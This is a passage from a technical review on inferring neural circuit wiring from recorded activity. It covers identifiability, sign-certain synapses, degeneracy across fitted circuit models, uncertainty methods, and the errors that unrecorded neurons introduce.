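and the only solution is W₁₁ = 0.9 and W₁₂ = 0. The same calculation for unit 2 gives the rest of W. The experimenter now knows that the units are unconnected.

This works because there are two independent equations for the two unknown weights. In general, each independent activity pattern gives one equation for the weights onto each neuron. If a neuron has 10 inputs, and so 10 unknown weights, but the recording contains only 6 independent patterns, then 10 − 6 = 4 free directions remain. A free direction is a combined change to the weights whose effects cancel in every recorded pattern. The earlier example of two neurons that always rise and fall together has one free direction, which is raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount.

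Suppose a neuron has 10 input weights, and the recorded activity of its inputs contains only mixtures of 6 independent patterns. The data then determine 6 combinations of the weights and leave 4 free directions, along which the weights can change without affecting the fit. Each free direction usually involves all 10 weights, so the data usually don't determine any individual weight. A longer recording does not help if it contains only mixtures of the same 6 patterns. In a fully connected network of 10 neurons, the same 4 directions are free for every neuron, so the weight matrix W, which has 100 entries, has 40 free dimensions.

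The count assumes that the experimenter can calculate a neuron's total input from its activity. This works for tanh, because each activity corresponds to exactly one total input. But if a neuron has a threshold, any total input below the threshold produces silence, so the experimenter cannot calculate the total input when the neuron is silent.

Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, worked out the consequences for networks whose neurons follow max(0, s). They consider steady activity, in which each stimulus produces one fixed pattern across the network. Since a neuron's activity then depends only on the weights onto that neuron, they can treat the neurons one at a time. Each direction in the space of those weights falls into one of three classes:

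- It is *constrained* if it corresponds to a pattern in which the neuron responded. The response gives the exact total input, and hence an equation.
- It is *semiconstrained* if it corresponds to a pattern in which the neuron was silent. The total input must be zero or less, but could be any such value.
- It is *unconstrained* if it corresponds to no recorded pattern. Any value fits.

If the neuron with 10 inputs responded in 4 of the 6 patterns and was silent in the other 2, it would have 4 constrained, 2 semiconstrained and 4 unconstrained directions. Using a linear model would turn the 2 silences into equations, which would overstate how much the data determine the weights.

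### When the sign of one synapse is certain

The full set of weights can be undetermined while every solution agrees about one synapse. Biswas and Fitzgerald illustrate this with a neuron that receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, through weights w₁ and w₂. It responds with activity 1 when both inputs are 1, and it is silent when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where a negative value can be read as activity below a baseline. The weights must satisfy

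w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ − w₂ ≤ 0.

There are infinitely many solutions, including (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). In all of them w₂ is at least 0.5, so the synapse from x₂ must exist and be excitatory. The synapse from x₁ could be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. A fitting procedure would return just one of these solutions, and a reader could not tell from it that the sign of w₂ is reliable and the sign of w₁ is not.

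A limit on the size of the weights can rule out more solutions. If √(w₁² + w₂²) must be less than 1, the solutions with w₁ at or below zero are too large, so the synapse from x₁ must also be excitatory. Biswas and Fitzgerald suppose that biology sets a limit of this kind, because neurons cannot have arbitrarily strong synapses.

For larger networks they derive an exact condition that applies when the input patterns are orthonormal. This means that each pattern has length 1 (the squares of its entries add up to 1) and that no pattern overlaps with any other. The sign of the synapse from a given input neuron is certain if and only if

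Y > L √((s² + v²) / (a² + s² + v²)).

Y is the overall size of the target neuron's responses, the square root of the sum of their squares, and L is the limit on the overall size of its weights. The other three quantities describe the input neuron:

- a measures how well its activity matches the target's responses across the patterns. The sign of a is the sign of the synapse, if that sign is certain.
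- s² adds up its squared activity in patterns where, judging by the sign of a, it should have helped to drive the target, but the target was silent.
- v² is 1 minus the sum of its squared activity over all the recorded patterns. It is large if the neuron was hardly active in them.

To apply the formula to the two-input example, we divide the patterns and responses by √2, which gives the patterns length 1 and makes Y = 0.71. For x₂, both s and v are zero, because x₂ was negative when the target was silent. The condition becomes Y > 0, which is true whatever the limit. For x₁, a² and s² are both 0.5, because x₁ was active when the target was silent. The condition becomes 0.71 > 0.71 L, so the sign is certain only if L is below 1, as before.

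An input neuron with a² = 0.5, s² = 0.1 and v² = 0.2 would need a Y of more than 61% of L. If a is zero, the condition requires Y to exceed L. No solution within the limit can produce such a response, so the data never determine the sign.

Noise can weaken these conclusions abruptly. If a neuron's weakest response is no larger than the measurement error, its true response could have been zero. That response then gives an inequality for the weights instead of an equation, and the data may no longer determine the sign of a synapse that had seemed certain.

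Biswas and Fitzgerald tested the theory on simulated networks. In networks with 4 to 100 input neurons and no feedback, the number of synapses that were certain grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, and all the predicted signs matched those in the fitted solutions. None of about 4,500 recurrent networks fitted to one set of responses violated the condition that allowed for thresholds and noise. A simpler condition that treated the neurons as linear sometimes predicted the wrong sign. These tests confirm the mathematics, but they cannot show that it describes a brain, because the predictions and the simulated networks use the same equations.

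Applying the condition to a real recording means assuming that the neurons follow the threshold rule, their activity is steady, the limit on the weights is known, and the recording includes every neuron that matters, which few recordings do. The patterns must also be orthonormal, but different stimuli often produce similar activity. For nearly orthonormal patterns, Biswas and Fitzgerald offer a cautious version of the condition that identifies fewer synapses. Even a synapse identified as certain is certain only within the model. Anatomists can look for it in the tissue, and its absence would be evidence that the model is wrong.

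### A criterion for claims about mechanism

In each argument so far, a claim fails if some network that contradicts it would have produced the same data. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, turns this into a quantity that also shows how much data a claim needs.

They begin with the set of experiments that a researcher is able to perform, where each experiment specifies what to impose on the network and what to record. For any rival mechanism, one can calculate how much evidence an average trial would provide against it if the true mechanism were at work. The measure of evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the true mechanism makes the result than the rival does. It is zero if both give every result the same probability. The information distance of a claim is

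D* = max over allocations of trials [ min over rivals that contradict the claim (average evidence per trial) ].

The researcher divides the trials among the experiments to get as much evidence as possible against the rival that is hardest to rule out.

He and colleagues prove that the claim can be certified only if D* is positive. Certifying a claim means asserting it under a rule that keeps the probability of asserting it when it is false to at most α. If D* is zero, a researcher following any such rule will assert the claim with probability at most α even when it is true, however many trials they run. If D* is positive, a rule under which the researcher is sure to eventually assert the claim when it is true needs an average of at least ln(1/α)/D* trials, which is about 300 for α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01.

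In the linear two-unit example, D* is zero for the claim that the units excite each other, because the unconnected network gives identical outputs. In Biswas and Fitzgerald's example, D* is positive for the claim that x₂ excites the target, if the measurements contain ordinary random noise. The closest a network without that excitation can get to the true responses of 1 and 0 is 0.5 and 0.5, and enough repetitions would reveal the difference.

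Whether D* is zero is a question of structural identifiability, applied to a single claim instead of to all the weights. The size of D* determines whether a real experiment could establish the claim. Requiring D* to be above zero is slightly stricter than requiring every rival to give different data, because D* is also zero when rivals can come arbitrarily close to the true data. A researcher can therefore never certify that two neurons have no connection, only that any connection is weaker than some stated value, since a sufficiently weak connection would be almost undetectable.

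### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

He and colleagues also constructed a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that behave the same way in a particular experiment. The units in both are either on or off. The recurrent network has four units, each receiving input from the other three. At every step, a unit is supposed to switch on if an odd number of those three were on and switch off otherwise, but it makes random errors. The four units follow this rule with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In the chain, unit 1 switches on or off purely at random, and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697.

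The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 again in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain. In the recurrent network, the initial state of unit 1 influences units 2, 3 and 4 at the first step, and all three influence unit 1 at the second. The initial state of every other unit enters the calculation twice and cancels out. In the chain, the state passes from unit 1 to unit 2 to unit 3. He and colleagues chose the copying probability so that errors would have the same total effect in both systems. In each, the output equals the input with probability 0.578, whatever the initial states of the other units.

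Recording inside the system can show whether it contains feedback, which no number of these trials can do. In the recurrent network, unit 2 depends on units 1, 3 and 4 after one step, but in the chain it depends only on unit 1. He and colleagues calculate that recording a single interior unit would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials, even if the sensor were wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units would give the same odds after about four trials.

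The systems behave the same way only at a delay of two steps. An experimenter could tell them apart without looking inside by comparing them after one step or three. The linear networks at the start of this section are harder to tell apart because they agree for every input at every delay.

He and colleagues also show that every recurrent network in their class has a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay. The twin contains a separate copy of every unit for each time step, so activity passes from one layer of copies to the next instead of returning to the same units. A network of 4 units observed after 10 steps has a twin with 44. Behaviour over a limited period therefore cannot establish feedback unless the researcher has some other reason to rule out the larger network. This is consistent with Albertini and Sontag's theorem, which requires the outputs to agree for every sequence of inputs,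 however long, and excludes networks in which some units receive no outside input.

He and colleagues also tested the criterion on claims about circuits in language models, where researchers can intervene on any unit. The criterion is harder to apply to brain recordings. To calculate D*, researchers have to list all the mechanisms that might be at work, and the guarantee fails if the true one is missing. The exact calculations of feedback cover networks of four or five on-off units, whereas a fitted model of a brain region may have hundreds of units and tens of thousands of weights. A researcher with such a model can still search for a network that fits the recording equally well but contradicts the claim. Finding one shows that the recording does not support the claim, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was too narrow.

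## How many different wirings fit equally well

Degeneracy means that many different wirings produce the same behaviour or activity. To measure it, a researcher collects as many well-fitting networks as possible and checks whether they agree on the claim in question. The result depends heavily on how the researcher searches for these networks.

### Twenty million versions of one small circuit

The best-studied example is the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles at the exit of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, first a group of pacemaker neurons, then the LP neuron, then the PY neurons. Physiologists had worked out which of these neurons inhibit which, but that left open whether the rhythm requires each synapse to have a particular strength.

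Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this by simulating the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse took one of five or six strengths, from 0 (no synapse) to 100 nanosiemens, enough to overwhelm the receiving neuron. The neurons came in several versions with different ion channels. This gave 135,000 combinations of synapses and 150 combinations of neurons, and Prinz and colleagues simulated all 20,250,000 resulting networks.

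In 4,047,375 of the simulated networks (20%), the neurons burst in the right order. In 452,516 (2.2%), 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, also fell within two standard deviations of the average in 99 lobsters. Among these 452,516 networks, six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. The rhythm therefore does not determine how strong any of the six is, or even whether it exists. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the networks. This synapse is also weak in real animals.

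Many different networks still fit under a stricter definition of a good fit. Prinz and colleagues chose three of the networks and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 measurements. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and most synapses still varied over the full range. A model of one animal should meet a standard closer to this one, because the rhythm varies less within an animal than between animals. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) found this for every measure of the rhythm in recordings from 346 crabs, in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*.

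Researchers can try every combination of parameter values only in small models. Testing five values for each of 31 parameters would take about 5 × 10²¹ simulations.

### Refitting from many starting points

For larger models, the simplest approach is to fit the same data repeatedly from different starting weights. The researcher sets a maximum error in advance, keeps every network that meets it, and checks whether the claim holds in each. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of fits. Fifty fits will usually reveal the common types of solution, but a type that occurs in 5% of fits has an 8% chance of being missed.

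In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, Stolting and Beer (2026) fitted a simplified pyloric circuit with 15 parameters, including nine weights. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and mutates the best circuits in a population, and reran it until they had 100 circuits with realistic burst order and timing. Across these circuits, seven parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range, so very different values of each can work. A span depends only on the highest and lowest values, so it does not show whether the rest cluster together. Stolting and Beer considered their sample too small to analyse how the parameters vary together.

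If a claim holds in some refits but not others, the data do not establish it, but refits may also agree because of the fitting procedure. Suppose that the data determine only the sum a + b, which is 5, and that gradient descent starts with both numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The error depends on a and b in the same way, so each step changes both by the same amount and leaves their difference fixed. Every fit therefore ends with a and b between 2.4 and 2.6. A hundred such fits would suggest that a is about 2.5, although the data allow any value. Starting values drawn from between −10 and 10 would lead to widely different values of a, showing that the data do not determine it.

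Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues found a similar bias in practice (*Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, 2020). They fitted eight parameters of a model neuron with a leading evolutionary algorithm and with their own method, which estimates the full range of parameters that fit. The algorithm's solutions matched the data equally well but came from small regions of that range. Using several algorithms and widely spread starting points reduces the risk of such false agreement but cannot eliminate it.

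### Profile likelihoods and sloppy directions

The profile likelihood, described earlier, is a more deliberate way to search for alternatives. It holds one parameter at each of a series of values and refits the rest of the model each time. If the measurement noise follows a bell curve, the parameter's 95% confidence interval contains the values at which the squared error, divided by the noise variance, is less than 3.84 above its minimum. In the earlier example of two instruments that measure a + b and a + 1.01b with an error of 0.1, a best fit of b = 3 gives an interval for b from about −25 to 31.

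Profiling 10,000 weights at 20 values each takes 200,000 refits. Researchers can often test a claim directly instead. To test the claim that region B drives region A, they can fix all the weights from B to A at zero and refit the rest. If the model fits about as well as before, the data do not support the claim.

A flat profile means the data do not determine the parameter. A steep profile is less conclusive, because the refits may have got stuck at poor solutions, which makes the interval look narrower than it is. Sudden jumps in the profile suggest this has happened, and starting each refit from several points makes it less likely.

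The Fisher information provides a cheaper test, with no refitting. Starting from one good fit, the researcher nudges each parameter in turn and records how much every output changes. These changes form a table J, with a row for each output and a column for each parameter. If all the measurements have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the Fisher information is

F = JᵀJ / σ².

The eigenvectors of F are directions in the space of parameters, and a direction with eigenvalue λ has an uncertainty of about 1/√λ. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, because a small step along them noticeably changes the output. Directions with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. For the two instruments,

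J = [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]],

and the eigenvalues of F are about 402 and 0.0025. In the stiff direction, a and b rise together, and the uncertainty is 0.05. In the sloppy direction, one rises while the other falls by almost the same amount, and the uncertainty is 20.

Computing F takes about one extra simulation per parameter, although for 10,000 weights F has 100 million entries. An eigenvalue close to zero indicates a sloppy direction, along which the parameters can change with little effect on the fit. But F describes only small changes around one solution, so a network with no sloppy directions can still have a very different wiring that fits equally well. For example, the excitatory network in the previous section has an inhibitory counterpart that behaves identically, and small changes to the weights would not reveal it.

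### Estimating the full range of solutions

Bayesian methods try to find every solution at once. The researcher specifies which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data (the prior), and the result is a probability distribution over the values that remain plausible afterwards (the posterior). The usual calculation requires the probability of the data given the parameters, which is impractical to compute for most detailed neuron models. Gonçalves and colleagues avoid this calculation by drawing many sets of parameters from the prior, simulating the data each set would produce, and training a neural network to infer a distribution over parameters from data. They then give the trained network the real recording.

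Most of the computation happens at the start. For a model of ion channels with eight parameters, Gonçalves and colleagues ran a million simulations, which took about 1,000 hours of processor time, and training the network took another 150. After that, the network took less than 10 milliseconds for each new recording.

They also applied the method to a recording of the pyloric rhythm from a crab. Their model had 31 parameters, 24 for the neurons' membranes and seven for the synapses, and they summarised the recording with 18 measurements. Many parameters, including synaptic strengths, could take a wide range of values. Two very different sets of parameters reproduced the rhythm closely, and the researchers found a continuous path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. When they stepped off the path in the most sensitive direction, the rhythm quickly broke down.

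Parameters with wide ranges can still matter. When Gonçalves and colleagues drew each parameter separately from its own range, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. When they fixed all but two parameters, the remaining two had to take narrowly tuned and often highly correlated values. For example, a change in a synapse's strength could offset a change in one of the receiving neuron's membrane currents, as physiologists have also found in experiments. A recording may therefore support a claim about how two parameters compensate for each other even when it does not determine the value of either.

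If the posterior for a parameter is as wide as the prior, the data barely constrain that parameter on its own. A narrow posterior may only reflect a narrow prior. The posterior also depends on which measurements the researcher chose. When Gonçalves and colleagues described a simulated neuron only by its number of spikes, the solutions produced the right number of spikes at the wrong times. The neural network can also make mistakes, so they checked it by simulating the solutions to which it assigned high probability. This check can find bad solutions that the network returned, but not good ones that it missed. Tests on simulated data with known parameters help detect missed solutions, because the true values should usually fall within the posterior.

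### Equally good networks that respond differently

Saini and Narayanan (2025), in *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation*, studied the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain that is thought to turn similar inputs into more distinct outputs. Their model contained 3,600 granule cells, which produce the output, and 730 other neurons (basket, mossy and HIPP cells). They generated 20,000 networks that differed only in eight synaptic weights, and gave each network 11 input patterns that changed gradually from one pattern to another. Only 47 networks (0.2%) separated the patterns well enough.

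The 47 networks were rare, but their weights spanned much of the range searched, and most pairs of weights were only weakly correlated. Networks can be this rare even when each weight varies widely, because restricting each of eight weights to about half its range would leave the same small share of networks (0.47 to the eighth power is about 0.002). The share also depends on the width of the range searched, so it is a poor measure of how well the data determine the weights.

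Saini and Narayanan then deleted each of the three other cell types from each of the 47 networks. Deleting the basket cells severely impaired separation in all of them. Deleting the mossy or HIPP cells had a large effect in some networks and almost none in others, and a few deletions even improved separation. Someone who studied only one network could have concluded that mossy cells are essential or that they are irrelevant, depending on the network. The model supports the claim about basket cells much better because it holds in all 47 networks.

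Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found another shared property in 100 pyloric models with very different parameters. They changed either the synapses or the neurons' own ion channels by random percentages, with 1,000 trials for each size of change. In all 100 models, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the channels, even though the strength of each synapse varied from model to model. Part of the difference may arise because each trial altered 27 channel strengths but only seven synapses.

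Disagreement between solutions can also reflect real differences between animals. Stolting and Beer cite measurements showing that the density of ion channels in the same pyloric neuron varies greatly between individuals. No single set of parameters is then correct for the species, and a researcher who averages parameters across several animals may get a circuit that does not work.

### Networks trained on the same task

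More wirings often fit equally well when a network is trained to perform a task than when it is fitted to recordings, because only its outputs have to match a target. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* showed this in 2021.

That paper trained networks with identical settings on several tasks and found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few types. A network's activity in response to the training inputs partly predicted which type of solution it had.

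Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured such differences in 3,400 networks. The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each task they started 50 networks from different random weights and trained them to a similar final error. They then varied the difficulty of the task, the size of the network, the penalties on the structure of its weights, and the amount of feature learning, which is how far training reshapes the network's internal activity. They compared the networks in three ways:

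- For *weights*, they calculated the square root of the summed squared differences between two weight matrices, after reordering the units to make the matrices as similar as possible.
- For *dynamics*, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity that predicts the next moment from the present one. The distance between two networks is the difference that remains between their rules after the best rotation or reflection.
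- For *behaviour*, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

The linear two-unit networks from the previous section show that the first two measures can differ. If we take each network's W as its linear rule, a reflection turns the unconnected network into the excitatory one, so the distance between their dynamics is zero, even though the distance between their weights is 0.8.

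Harder tasks and stronger feature learning made the dynamics more similar but the weights more different. The result for dynamics supports the "contravariance principle", Cao and Yamins's proposal that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. A researcher who trains networks on a harder task may therefore learn more about the brain's dynamics, but should not expect to learn more about its wiring. Larger networks and penalties on the weights reduced all three kinds of difference. However, a penalty makes the networks more alike by favouring one kind of solution, so their similarity is evidence about the brain only if the brain favours similar solutions.

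The measure of weights also exaggerates some differences. It allows for reordering the units but not for reversing their signs, even though reversing the signs doesn't change how a tanh network behaves. It would give a distance of 1.13 between the excitatory tanh network and its inhibitory counterpart.

### Features that all good fits share

If every network that fits the data shares a feature, the data identify that feature, even if they determine none of the weights. This is enough for many scientific questions. A researcher who wants to know how an animal ignores a distracting signal may not need to know the strength of any particular synapse.

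Fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same once the network reaches them, are one such feature. For example, a single tanh unit that feeds back to itself with a weight of 2 can stay at about 0.96 or −0.96 after its input ends, so its activity records which of two signals it received. Any weight above 1 gives two stable states. Someone who knows only that such a unit can store either signal can infer that it has two stable states, but not its exact weight.

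Another candidate is low-rank structure, in which a few patterns account for the whole weight matrix. In the simplest case, every weight is a product, W_ij = m_i n_j, so two lists of N numbers replace a table of N². The network's response depends on how closely its activity matches the list n, and many different sets of weights can produce the same response.

*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) developed this idea into a method for finding a small circuit within a large network. Langdon and Engel model the activity y of N neurons as y = Qx, where x is the activity of a few nodes and Q is a matrix that maps each node's activity onto many neurons. The nodes drive one another through a small weight matrix w, receive the task's inputs and produce its outputs. They fit Q, w and the input and output weights to the recorded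 activity and the behaviour together.

They tested the method on an artificial network of 50 units, trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A latent circuit of eight nodes accounted for 96% of the variance in the units' activity on new trials. In this circuit, the node for each cue inhibited the nodes for the other feature. Earlier analyses, based on correlations between activity and task variables, had found little suppression of the irrelevant signal in such networks.

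Langdon and Engel then checked the circuit against the trained network's actual weights W. If the latent circuit is right, then

QᵀWQ = w,

at least approximately. Only the activity and behaviour had gone into the fit, so a match is real evidence. The equation constrains only 64 combinations of the 2,500 weights, which is why very different weight matrices can contain the same latent circuit.

Langdon and Engel also used the circuit to predict the effects of changing the network. Strengthening the circuit's connection from node j to node i by δ corresponds to adding δ q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q. This changes many weights at once in a specific pattern. They changed the weights this way, also changed the units' activity, and confirmed the predicted effects on the network's choices.

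When Langdon and Engel fitted the model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the same task, they again found suppression of the irrelevant signal. This result has less support because the monkeys' W is unknown, which makes the first check impossible, and because the recordings were existing data.

More than one latent circuit may also fit equally well. If the nodes were linear, any rotation of them would fit equally well and could change the signs of their connections. Langdon and Engel limit this freedom by giving the nodes a threshold and tying each one to a particular input or output of the task. These constraints do not prove that the circuit is unique, but checking by refitting and profiling takes much less computation for 64 weights than for 2,500.

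Researchers also have to show that a feature is common to all good fits. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned the same task with different internal structures. In most training runs, the units that generated the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the others. The paper recommends checking many runs before treating such a feature as part of the mechanism.

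Repeated training runs may miss other solutions if training favours one kind. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. On classic neuroscience tasks, ordinary training tends to produce networks that store information in fixed points or in slowly changing activity. The networks trained with the penalty used neither method on any of the tasks and instead stored the information in constantly changing patterns. Some of them did better than the usual solutions under difficult conditions not included in training.

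If fixed points appear in every ordinary refit, that is weak evidence that the task requires them. A researcher can make a stronger case by penalising fixed points during fitting and showing that the fit gets worse without them. Even then, all the fits may share a wrong feature if the model leaves out neurons that influence the recorded ones.

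## Errors from unrecorded neurons and wrong model assumptions

Wrong equations and unrecorded neurons can both give every fit the same error. A longer recording of the same kind does not correct this error, because the fits just agree more closely on the same wrong weights. Researchers can look for such errors by testing the fitting procedure on a network whose wiring is known.

### The teacher-student test

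In a teacher-student test, the known network is the teacher and the fitted model is the student. The test has four steps:

1. Build a teacher that could plausibly have produced the real recording.
2. Simulate its activity and keep only what the real experiment would have captured, with the same number of neurons, the same duration and similar noise.
3. Fit the student to this simulated recording, using exactly the procedure planned for the real one.
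4. Compare the student with the teacher on the point at issue, such as the sign of a weight or the existence of a fixed point.

It helps to start with an easy test, in which the student has the same equations as the teacher and every neuron is recorded, and then remove these advantages one at a time. If the student recovers the wiring until most of the neurons are hidden, the hidden neurons caused the failure. It also helps to simulate a teacher for which the claim is false. If a student fitted to that teacher still supports the claim, the same result from a brain is weak evidence for it.

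A failure on this test proves that the procedure can go wrong in a particular way, but a success is less conclusive because the brain may differ from every teacher the researcher simulated.

### Invented connections between correlated neurons

*Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) tested inference methods on unlimited data from every neuron in a simulated circuit. Even sophisticated methods inferred connections between neurons that were strongly correlated but unconnected. This error is a bias, so collecting more data does not remove it.

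A good method need not mistake correlation for connection. Suppose neuron C drives neurons A and B, which are not connected to each other. A and B are correlated, but once the method accounts for C's activity, B's activity does not improve its prediction of A. This is called explaining away. Das and Fiete found that it fails when the model used for inference differs from the true dynamics.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let C's activity be −1, 0 or 1, each for a third of the time, and let A and B each respond with max(0, C) plus noise of their own. A researcher records all three neurons but wrongly assumes that they are linear, and fits

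A = w_C C + w_B B + constant.

A straight line cannot follow the bend at zero, where C starts to have an effect. B's activity contains the same bend, so the fit improves if B gets some of the credit. With unlimited data, the fitted weights are as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise in A and in B | Correlation between A and B | Fitted weight from B (true value 0) | Fitted weight from C |
|---|---|---|---|
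| 1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

A model with the right curve would give B a weight of zero in every row, because B has no connection to A. With the wrong curve, B's weight grows with the correlation, and in the last row B gets almost all the weight.

Das and Fiete's circuit was a ring of neurons. Each neuron's outgoing weights followed the same "Mexican hat" profile, with a central peak and a dip on either side. A single number, r, multiplied all the weights, so the researchers could strengthen the coupling without changing which neurons were connected. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), weak weights suit a circuit that passes on sensory signals, medium weights suit one that amplifies them, and strong weights suit one that holds a memory. With strong weights, the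 network generated its own patterns of activity, and the inference methods mistook the resulting correlations for connections.

Das and Fiete point out that every model of a brain simplifies its neurons, so some mismatch between model and brain is inevitable. The strength of the correlations between neurons roughly indicates how much error this mismatch causes in the inferred wiring. Claims about memory circuits deserve particular suspicion because memory is often attributed to strong recurrent coupling.

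Das and Fiete propose changing the activity before recording it. A simple suppressive signal pushes the whole network far from its usual state, and the researcher uses the activity that follows shortly afterwards. The network has presumably not yet rebuilt its usual patterns, so the remaining correlations reflect direct connections more closely. Das and Fiete suggest that with enough such data, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*, the experimenter would not need to control individual neurons. The 2019 preprint, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also proposed injecting strong noise, which corresponds to moving from the last row of the table towards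 the first. These remedies are promising but tentative, and the published abstract says only that suppression "might" reduce the bias.

Another possibility is to use only the fastest fluctuations. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (2026) derives such a method and speculates that it works whenever the network's collective patterns change slowly enough. The paper leaves unrecorded neurons to later work.

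### How hidden neurons change the fitted weights

Most recordings capture a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. The best-known consequence is the common input problem, in which an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones and their correlation looks like a direct connection between them. *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (Soudry, Keshri and colleagues, 2013) describes this as perhaps the biggest challenge in inferring connectivity from activity.

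Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, worked out exactly what a linear student learns in this situation. Their teacher follows

τ dz/dt = −z + W z + noise,

where z lists the activities of all its neurons and τ is the time constant of a single neuron. The student follows the same equation, but has one unit for each recorded neuron and its own weight matrix, A. With an unlimited recording, and no penalty on large weights, the best-fitting student has

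A = P W S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ)⁻¹.

S is the covariance matrix of the teacher's activity, whose entries show how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. P is a table of zeros and ones that selects the recorded neurons, and Pᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. P S Pᵀ is therefore the covariance of the recorded neurons alone. (The paper writes B for the teacher's weights and includes a penalty, ρ, which is zero here.)

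The formula is ordinary linear regression. Its first part, P W S Pᵀ, contains the covariances between each recorded neuron's total input from the network and the activity of the recorded neurons. Multiplying by (P S Pᵀ)⁻¹ turns these covariances into weights. If the recording includes every neuron, P has no effect, S cancels, and A equals W.

To see what happens otherwise, we can separate the recorded neurons (r) from the hidden ones (h):

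A = W_rr + W_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹.

W_rr contains the true weights among the recorded neurons, and the rest is error. W_rh contains the weights from hidden neurons to recorded ones, and S_hr S_rr⁻¹ gives the best linear prediction of the hidden activity from the recorded activity. Fitting therefore adds each hidden neuron's influence to the student's weights from the recorded neurons that best predict its activity. The error disappears if the hidden neurons do not drive the recorded ones, or if hidden and recorded activity are uncorrelated.

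In the smallest example, one hidden neuron drives one recorded neuron with a weight of 1, and there are no other connections. If both receive independent noise, scaled so that the hidden neuron's variance is 1, then the recorded neuron's variance is 1.5 and their covariance is 0.5. The student has a single weight, from the recorded neuron to itself:

A = 0 + 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33.

The student excites itself although no neuron in the teacher does. If the recorded neuron is instead the last in a chain of 100, the same calculation gives a self-excitation weight of 0.91. When a unit excites itself with weight A, its activity decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − A), which is about 11τ here. Slow fluctuations reach the recorded neuron from the hidden part of the chain, and the student models them as the result of that neuron exciting itself.

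Nonlinear methods have a similar problem. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) shows that the couplings its method infers combine direct effects with effects that pass through unrecorded neurons. They also include a bias that depends on how the unrecorded neurons correlate with the recorded ones.

*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examined models that explain a neuron's activity by stimuli, recorded neurons and hidden sources of variation. It found that non-identifiability, where the data do not determine the weights, made the estimates systematically wrong without making them more variable. Repeated fits could therefore agree closely on a wrong value, and an undetermined weight could have a narrow error bar. Choosing which parameters to include before estimating their sizes reduced the error.

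### A feedforward chain mistaken for a line attractor

A fitted model may not recover individual weights, but it might still show correctly how a circuit holds a memory. Qian and colleagues tested this with two 500-neuron teachers that add up an input over time using different mechanisms.

One teacher is a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity sustains itself and all others fade quickly. The recurrent weights multiply this pattern by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. The pattern fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), where τ is the time constant of a single neuron, so an eigenvalue of 0.999 makes it last 1,000 times as long as the neuron's activity. The other teacher is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern passes its activity on to the next, and the memory lasts while the signal travels along the chain. No pattern sustains itself, and all the eigenvalues are zero. Each pattern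 is spread over many neurons, so the chain is not obvious from the recording.

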